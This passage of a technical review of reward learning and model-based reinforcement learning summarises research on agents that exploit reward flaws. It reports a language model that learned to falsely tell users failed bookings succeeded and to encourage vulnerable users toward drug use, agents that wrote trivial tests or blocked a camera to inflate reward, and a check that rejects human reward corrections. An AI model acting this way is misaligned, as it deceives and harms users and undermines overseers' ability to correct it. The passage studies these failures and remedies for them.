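In the MCVL paper's version of rocks and diamonds, a switch makes each rock appear to be worth +10 per step, although its true value is −1. Ordinary DDQN exploits such flaws. Across four grid tasks and three simulated robots, MCVL avoided exploiting them and performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Each result covers ten runs.

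The check has to forecast many updates ahead. Comparing the agent before and after a single update did not reliably prevent the problem, because the behaviour changed only once the critic and the reward model already favoured it. Freezing the reward model after the first phase was simpler and often worked. Training on the frozen model matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but failed badly where the model contained errors.

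Opryshko and colleagues bound the error in the score used for this check. If the reward model is off by at most $\epsilon_R$, the action values by at most $\epsilon_Q$, and the simulation runs $n$ steps with correct dynamics, the score is off by at most

$$\epsilon = \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R + \gamma^n \epsilon_Q$$

MCVL is guaranteed to reject a step only if learning from it would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$. With a discount of 0.9, five simulated steps, a reward error of 0.1 and a value error of 1, $\epsilon$ is about 1. MCVL would then be guaranteed to catch only losses above 2, which is as much as the corrected right exit is worth in the whole row.

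MCVL also needs a dynamics model or simulator for the scoring step. The main experiments used the true dynamics, but a learned model worked in the one grid task where the team tried it. The method also needs early data free of exploits, and without such data it did no better than the algorithm it wraps. On the simulated robots, it made training take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

The check also causes problems when people keep correcting an agent's reward, because it protects whatever the agent values now. If the left exit's reward drops from 4 to 1, the first record with a 1 disagrees with the reward model and triggers the check. If the forecast runs long enough to change the policy, the copy that learns from the record walks from s1 to the right exit, which the old reward model scores at 1.31. The other copy leaves by the left exit, which the old model scores at 4, so MCVL rejects the correction.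 Genuine reward updates would have to bypass the check, and the system would need a way to identify them.

### When the reward is in a person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose reward functions change over time, partly in response to the agent's actions. In one example, a recommender system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. The first step is worth −100 under his original preferences, but once he has changed, each further step is worth 100 to him. A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step will convert him whenever it plans over three or more steps.

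Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences removes the system's incentive to change them, which is the idea behind optimising the current reward function. But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system with this objective keeps him one, and draws him back in if he loses interest. Collecting new feedback doesn't necessarily help, because Bob will ask to stay as he is.

An assistant that follows a person's initial preferences can also change them. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. The assistant encourages him until he succeeds. He then hates his life and scores it −10 at each step, but the assistant keeps pushing him to write.

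These examples violate an assumption behind the safety result for the variant that ignores changes. A reward model in a computer can stay private to the agent, but a person's preferences affect what the person does next, so they are part of the environment the agent predicts. A dynamics model that includes the person will learn how actions change preferences, and a planner can use that knowledge even if it never modifies its reward model.

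A shorter planning horizon helps only with some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues proved, for a simple class of cases where the preference change is permanent, that influence is always optimal over a long enough horizon if it leads to a higher average reward in the long run. But a recommender that looks just one step ahead may choose clickbait, which raises engagement now and reduces the user's trust later. Planning over a longer horizon would take that loss into account.

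A comparison of eight objectives found that each either leaves some incentive for unwanted influence or is too cautious. The most cautious one accepts only policies that every version of the person would prefer to the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this test is doing nothing.

### Language models and their users

A model can learn to manipulate human feedback without a planner. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained language model, on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to users, and the next round of training reinforced what they liked. Although the training explored only by random sampling, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

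In one setting, a ticket-booking tool failed without the user seeing. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users wrote about temptations such as drug use and rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in. When only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background, encouraged only them, and gave everyone else normal advice. An average rating over all users would hide this behaviour.

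Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety data into the training did little to reduce the behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, so the size of the effect in real people is unknown, but the mechanism requires only that some people reliably approve of something that harms them.

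A separate dynamics model wouldn't fix this, because the ratings are wrong and any reward model fitted to them inherits the error. With ReQueST, raters judge imagined behaviour, which takes the agent's real actions out of the feedback loop, but they can misjudge imagined clips as well.

### Short horizons with human foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to remove the incentive by changing how far ahead training looks. An ordinary agent learns to set up future reward, including reward that it gets by undermining later checks. MONA trains each action only on

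$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must judge before seeing how things turn out. The agent can still follow long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues showed with the causal diagrams that Everitt uses that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or later rewards, whereas an ordinary agent does.

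In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A checker confirmed that each test was valid but not that the tests covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were trivial to pass, so it earned a high measured reward, but its code did poorly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code. In a gridworld experiment, an agent given ordinary training blocked a camera so that it could score twice, while an agent trained with MONA did not.

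When the overseer's approval depended on observed outcomes, the problem came back. MONA also does not prevent exploits that take a single action, or stop an agent from persuading the overseer with a misleading explanation. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, each conversation about temptation consisted of one reply, so a short horizon would not have stopped the model from encouraging vulnerable users.

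$r^A$ resembles the shaped rewards that made looking ahead unnecessary in the row, except that the forecast comes from a person. MONA therefore deliberately puts the overseer's beliefs about the dynamics into the reward, and those beliefs go out of date when the layout changes. A planner that searched many steps ahead with the same reward would regain the incentive to influence later approval, so MONA limits how much an agent can use a dynamics model. This lowers performance, because the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to understand. Farquhar and colleagues judged this loss too large for the systems of early 2025 and developed the method for more capable ones.

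## What the separation costs compared with soft actor-critic

A separate dynamics model somewhat reduces how much an agent must relearn after a reward update, but it adds model errors and computation that a soft actor-critic agent doesn't have.

### Errors that grow along a plan

A dynamics model learns to predict one step. A planner chains these predictions, so each one starts from the errors of those before it, which is called compounding error. If a model misplaces a robot's hand by 1 cm at each step, and the physics magnifies any existing error by 20% per step, the predicted hand is 3.6 cm off after 3 steps, 26 cm off after 10 and 1.9 m off after 20.

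Wei and colleagues give a bound that ties the error in the return to the one-step error:

$$\big|J_{\hat M}(\pi) - J_M(\pi)\big| \le \frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\sqrt{\epsilon_M} + 2\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}\Big)$$

$J_M(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the real environment, $J_{\hat M}(\pi)$ is its expected return in the model, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The model error $\epsilon_M$ is the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the real and predicted next-state distributions, averaged over the states the data-collecting policy visited. The policy shift $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest KL divergence in any state between $\pi$ and the data-collecting policy.

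An agent with discount $\gamma$ looks roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, so the bound grows with the square of the horizon. The table assumes a maximum reward of 1, an unchanged policy, and a deterministic environment where the model gives the true next state a probability of 99%, which makes $\epsilon_M$ about 0.01.

| Discount | Horizon, and highest possible return | Bound on the return error | $\epsilon_M$ needed to guarantee an error below 1 |
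|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 12.8 | 0.00006 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,404 | 0.000000005 |

At a discount of 0.9, the bound is already larger than any possible return, so it guarantees nothing. Actual errors are usually much smaller. For example, in the five-state row after the reward update, suppose a model wrongly predicts a 10% chance of staying put at every step right. For an agent that always goes right, the model underestimates the value of s5 by 1.1% and the value of s1 by 5.4%, or 0.07. The bound for this model is about 83.

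The second term matters more when the reward changes. In s3, a fully trained SAC actor with a temperature of 0.1 steps left 99.8% of the time before the update and should step right about 96% of the time after it. That shift alone pushes the bound above 1,000. The model may still be accurate about steps right, but its accuracy along the old path no longer guarantees that. Wei and colleagues add that in complex environments the model error may never reach zero, however much data the agent collects, because the network is too small or has the wrong form.

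### Plans that exploit the model

A planner also makes errors worse by searching among them. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) describe model exploitation as a policy finding transitions that the model gets wrong and using them to reach high predicted returns. For example, an agent may pass through walls in a simulated maze. They consider model exploitation essentially unavoidable with an imperfect model.

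Small errors can produce this effect. TD-MPC2, which many current planning agents build on, compares 512 action sequences in each round of its search. If all 512 are really worth 1 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will be about 1.3, and the planner will pick that sequence because of its error.

One remedy is to average several models. If four models made independent errors, the excess would fall from 0.3 to 0.15. Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EfficientTDMPC* on BMPC, a descendant of TD-MPC2 whose policy network learns to imitate the planner. On five tasks, replacing the single dynamics model with 2, 4 and 8 models raised the area under the learning curve by 10%, 22% and 33%, respectively.

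Another remedy is to keep the simulated sequences short. TD-MPC2 searches three steps ahead and adds a learned value for the rest. This limits compounding error, but the learned value is out of date after every reward update, which is the problem that misled the one-step planner in the row. Evers and colleagues search six steps ahead and average the estimates from every depth, so a plan has to score well at every depth. This reduces noise when the reward is fixed, but just after a reward update it would probably slow the agent's adaptation, because the estimates from the first few depths depend almost entirely on the old values.

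Pessimism is the third common remedy. MOPO, an agent that learns from fixed recordings, subtracts a penalty from the reward where its models' predictions differ. MOReL stops a simulated sequence when the uncertainty passes a threshold, and COMBO lowers the values of actions that the recordings don't cover. All three keep the agent near its data, which may be the wrong place after a reward update, as it was for the pessimistic agent that kept taking the left exit. Evers and colleagues found that an uncertainty penalty helped in tasks where an episode can end early, such as when a robot falls, but not in the others they tried, so they use it only in tasks that can end early.

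Search can fail even when the model is perfect. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a chain where one of ten actions moves the agent forward and the other nine lead to a dead end. If a planner samples 1,000 random sequences of three steps, it has a 63% chance of finding one that stays on the chain. For sequences of ten steps, the chance is one in ten million.

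Chang and colleagues then added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, a model-free agent. MR.Q learns to predict the next state and the reward only to obtain useful features, from which it learns action values without planning. Its predictions were about as accurate as TD-MPC2's, but planning lowered MR.Q's score on 16 of 17 tasks, while it raised TD-MPC2's on 12 of the same 17.

They trace the problem to the value function. The planner chooses the actions that go into the buffer, but the value targets use the policy network's actions at the next state. The buffer contains few examples of those actions, so overestimates of their values go uncorrected, and the planner then steers towards these overestimates. Their agent, MRS.Q, adds planning to MR.Q and uses the lowest estimate from ten value networks wherever it needs a value, which mostly removes the overestimation.

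### Repairing the dynamics model with human judgements

An agent that can act may correct its dynamics model by trying the doubtful step. An agent with only fixed recordings can't, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues proposed in July 2026 that people could correct the model instead. Their approach uses the Bradley-Terry formula from reward learning and replaces a clip's summed reward with the logarithm of its probability under the dynamics model $\hat T$:

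$$\hat P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] = \frac{e^{\ell(\sigma^0)}}{e^{\ell(\sigma^0)}+e^{\ell(\sigma^1)}}, \qquad \ell(\sigma)=\sum_t \log \hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The person chooses the more physically realistic clip, not the better outcome. Suppose the dynamics model gives an 80% chance that a step left from s2 leads to s5 and a 20% chance that it leads to s1. For one clip of each outcome, the formula gives a probability of 0.8 that the person will choose the jump to s5. The person chooses the step to s1, so the loss is 1.61, and training moves probability from s5 to s1. If the system had asked which clip was better, the answer could have put the dynamics model's mistake into the reward model, as in the earlier example with the same faulty step.

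Training a model on comparisons takes far more examples than training it on recorded transitions. On small puzzle games, a model trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match the error of one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. Christiano and colleagues measured three to five seconds per comparison, so a million would take one person more than 800 hours.

RENEW reduces the number of comparisons by starting from a trained model and asking mainly about states where the models in an ensemble make different predictions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues pretrained models of mazes on 500 transitions each, then gave them 1,600 comparisons, which would take about two hours at the same speed. The table shows the share of transitions that the models predicted correctly.

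| Maze | Before | Questions spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

On the puzzle game Sokoban, evenly spread questions made the pretrained model worse, while RENEW improved it. In every experiment, the judge was a program that knew the true transitions and never made a mistake. The tests measured prediction accuracy, not whether a planner using the repaired models earned more reward. The method is of little use to an agent that can act safely.

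### Scores on shared benchmarks

The standard benchmarks give every agent a fixed, known reward, so they measure how much a dynamics model improves or worsens performance on a single task, without the reward updates that the separation is meant to help with. The planners that score best on them also don't fully separate dynamics from reward. TD-MPC2 and its descendants train their reward and value networks on states predicted by the dynamics model, and Evers and colleagues note that these networks learn to compensate for the model's errors. A new reward model would have to learn the same corrections.

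Chang and colleagues ran each of the main agents ten times per task, for a million steps each time. The table's Gym column is scaled so that TD3, an older model-free method, scores 1. The other columns show scores divided by 1,000. HumanoidBench is a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, with or without movable hands. SimbaV2 is a model-free agent with a large, carefully normalised network.

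| Agent | Plans? | Gym (5 tasks) | DeepMind Control (28) | HumanoidBench, no hands (13) | HumanoidBench, hands (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | no | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| SimbaV2 | no | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| TD-MPC2 | yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| BMPC | yes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Most planners did badly on Gym, where most episodes end when the robot falls. On Gym's Humanoid task, the planner TD-MPC2 scored 297 and the model-free MR.Q scored 10,223. Scores were closer on the DeepMind Control tasks, where planning helped mainly with complicated bodies. On humanoid walking, BMPC scored 901 and MR.Q scored 662. Planning helped most with HumanoidBench's humanoid with hands, where MRS.Q scored 783 on running, MR.Q 44 and SimbaV2 19. The HumanoidBench comparison isn't perfectly even, because the model-free agents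 repeated each action twice and most of the planners didn't.

The order can reverse on individual tasks. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) compares TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 with BRO, a model-free agent with a large critic and periodic resets. On a task where a one-legged robot hops, TD-MPC2 scored 425, BRO 295 and DreamerV3 116. On a task where a simulated fish swims, DreamerV3 scored 813, TD-MPC2 659 and BRO 618. The paper's own agent, DR.Q, which learns model-based features as MR.Q does, scored 384 on hopping and 808 on swimming.

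SAC has improved a great deal. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses networks of 2.5 million weights, around ten times the usual size, and keeps them stable by limiting the size of the weights, features and gradients. It was tested on 40 tasks with a single simulated robot at a time, where data are scarce. On the representative tasks shown in the paper, its learning curves were ahead of those of TD-MPC2, MR.Q and SimbaV2. *WarpSAC* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) raised FlashSAC's area under the learning curve by 4.5% over nine such tasks, mainly by training more often on recent transitions.

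Planners have improved too. EfficientTDMPC, which combines the averaged dynamics models with the six-step search, reached BMPC's final score with 57% fewer steps. The EfficientTDMPC paper has no comparison with FlashSAC, and Kim and colleagues compared FlashSAC with TD-MPC2 but not with its successors. So it is unclear whether the best planner or the best SAC variant now needs less data.

When data are plentiful, the dynamics model loses its main advantage. Kim and colleagues trained FlashSAC on 50 million steps from 1,024 simulated robots running in parallel. FlashSAC could make a real humanoid walk on flat ground after about 20 minutes of training in simulation, while PPO, the standard on-policy method, needed about three hours. Wu and colleagues found that some of SAC's safeguards hurt performance with this much data. When they removed the second critic and the limits on weight size, success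 on one task, moving a box with a humanoid, rose from 19.8% to 96.4%.

Results for these fast variants are uneven. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes a fast version of SAC that controls all of a humanoid's joints. *FastDSAC* (2026) reports that the same method performed worse and less consistently on HumanoidBench than on easier walking tasks, and that on two of those its return peaked early and then declined.

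Some of these improvements might also backfire when the reward changes. Sampling recent transitions more often suits a fixed reward, but after a reward update the agent may most need some of its oldest transitions, such as the few that show the right exit in the row.

### Computation and tuning

For every action, TD-MPC2's planner simulates 512 three-step sequences in each of six rounds, or about 9,200 predicted steps. EfficientTDMPC, with four dynamics models and six-step sequences, predicts about 74,000 steps. A SAC agent runs its policy network once per action. In *Generative Actor-Critic with Soft Bridge Policies* (2026), one pass through a model-free policy network took 61 to 75 microseconds on a laptop processor. The humanoid that Kim and colleagues tested chose 50 actions per second, or one every 20,000 microseconds.

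Chang and colleagues timed a million steps of training on one Gym task, HalfCheetah, with the same hardware for every agent.

| Agent | Time |
|---|---|
| MR.Q | 10 hours |
| MR.Q with ten value networks | 16 hours |
| TD-MPC2 | 45 hours |
| MRS.Q | 53 hours |

Planning therefore took about 37 of MRS.Q's 53 hours, or 0.13 seconds per training step. These times are high partly because Chang and colleagues switched off code compilation for all agents. On a data-centre GPU, EfficientTDMPC took 47 minutes per 100,000 steps, compared with 45 for BMPC. At that rate, EfficientTDMPC would take about eight hours for a million steps. Its extra dynamics models added little time because Evers and colleagues cut the search that refreshes old training targets to an eighth of its size.

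Some agents don't work well without a search at decision time. According to *Dream-MPC* (2026), TD-MPC2's policy network performs far worse alone than with its planner. DreamerV3 needs no search, but it has to train on imagined sequences. In *Space Robotics Bench* (2025), it learned more than PPO from the same data on nearly all tasks but took 5.3 times as long as PPO to train for the same number of steps. *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) reports that its model-free agent used half the computation of TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 and matched TD-MPC2 on HumanoidBench.

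The difference in tuning effort is smaller. A planner adds settings such as the horizon, the number of sequences and the amount of noise. MRS.Q adds nine, but Chang and colleagues took nearly all of them from TD-MPC2 and used one set of values for more than 50 tasks. FlashSAC also uses a single configuration, apart from the discount, for all its parallel-simulation tasks, and changes a few values, such as the batch size, when data are scarce. The new methods on both sides require a choice that depends on the task. WarpSAC has one version for scarce data and one for plentiful data, and EfficientTDMPC requires specifying whether episodes can end early. Someone who trains an agent on a learned reward would also have to choose these settings without a true reward to check them against.

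### When a dynamics model provably needs less data

In some settings, learning the dynamics takes far less data than learning values directly. This can happen when the state consists of many variables, each of which depends on only a few others. Suppose an environment has 20 switches, and each switch's next position depends on its own position, one neighbour's position and which of two actions the agent takes. A dynamics model needs 8 entries per switch, or 160 in total. A table of action values needs one entry for every combination of switch positions and action, or about 2.1 million. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) proves that in some environments of this type, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with episode length for a broad class of model-free methods, but only polynomially for a model-based method.

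Tu and Recht (2019), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, found a smaller gap in a control problem where the next state is a linear function of the state and action and the cost is quadratic. A simple model-based method can evaluate a fixed controller with fewer samples than a model-free one, by at least a factor of the number of state variables.

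Such a gap arises because each recorded step gives the model-based method more equations than the model-free method. With 10 state variables and 4 controls, the dynamics have 10 × 14 = 140 unknown numbers. Each step shows all 10 variables of the next state, which gives 10 equations, so without noise 14 steps are enough. The action value is a quadratic function with 105 unknown numbers, and each step gives only one equation, so the model-free method needs 105 steps.

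The advantage depends on the dynamics having simple structure that the model can use, since a plain table gains nothing over a replay buffer. The theorem about model-free methods applies only to those that access states through the values their candidate functions assign to them. MR.Q trains its features to predict the next state, so it probably gets some of the benefit without planning. When a simulator can supply 50 million steps, an agent that needs ten times more data than another may still finish sooner.

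With a learned reward, the saving also covers only environment steps, and not the comparisons that people have to make.

### The cost of many reward updates

Whether planning pays off depends on how often the reward changes. Let $F$ be the one-off cost of collecting data for the dynamics model and training it. The agent then goes through $n$ reward updates, counting the first reward as one, and takes $k$ actions after each. The total costs are

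$$C_{\text{planner}} = F + n\,(r + m + kp), \qquad C_{\text{SAC}} = n\,(r + L + ka)$$

where, for each reward update, $r$ is the cost of collecting comparisons and fitting the reward model, $m$ is the cost of keeping the dynamics model accurate in the places the new reward leads to, and $L$ is the cost of relearning the critic and the actor. For each action, $p$ is the cost of planning and $a$ is the cost of running the policy network. The reward term $r$ cancels, and the planner becomes cheaper once

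$$n > \frac{F}{L - m - k(p-a)}$$

If the denominator is zero or negative, the planner never catches up.

Chang and colleagues measured 0.13 seconds per action for planning and 0.036 seconds per training step for MR.Q, which allows a rough estimate. Suppose that relearning takes 100,000 such steps, or one hour, and that the dynamics model takes three hours to train and needs no maintenance. The first two rows use the intervals between reward updates in PEBBLE's experiments.

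| Actions between reward updates | Planning time per update | Relearning time per update | Planner cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 (robot arm) | 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 4th update |
| 20,000 (walking) | 44 minutes | 60 minutes | 12th update |
| 50,000 | 111 minutes | 60 minutes | never |

If the dynamics model needs ten minutes of retraining after each reward update, the walking tasks break even at the 33rd update instead of the 12th. The result depends mostly on how long planning an action takes relative to a training step. That ratio was 3.7, so planning saves time only if the agent would otherwise need more than 3.7 relearning steps for each action it takes before the next reward update. Small reward updates, which leave the best actions nearly unchanged, rarely need that many.

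The same formula works with environment steps in place of computing time, as in MoP-RL's break-even counts. On a physical robot, steps usually matter more than computing time. A planner then has the advantage if SAC must collect new data after every reward update, but not if the relabelled buffer already covers what the new reward requires. An agent like Dreamer, which relearns inside its dynamics model, falls in between.

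A fast simulator favours SAC even when the reward changes often. If someone corrected the reward for the humanoid's walk on flat ground, retraining FlashSAC from scratch would take about 20 minutes. At 0.13 seconds per action, a planner would take the same time to compute about 9,000 actions, enough for three minutes of walking at 50 actions per second. It would also be too slow to control the robot at that rate. But the simulator already serves as a dynamics model, because it predicts the result of every action and stays valid under any reward. Someone had to build it, and for a task such as scrambling an egg, where no good simulator exists, the agent has to spend $F$ learning a dynamics model or relearn from real experience.
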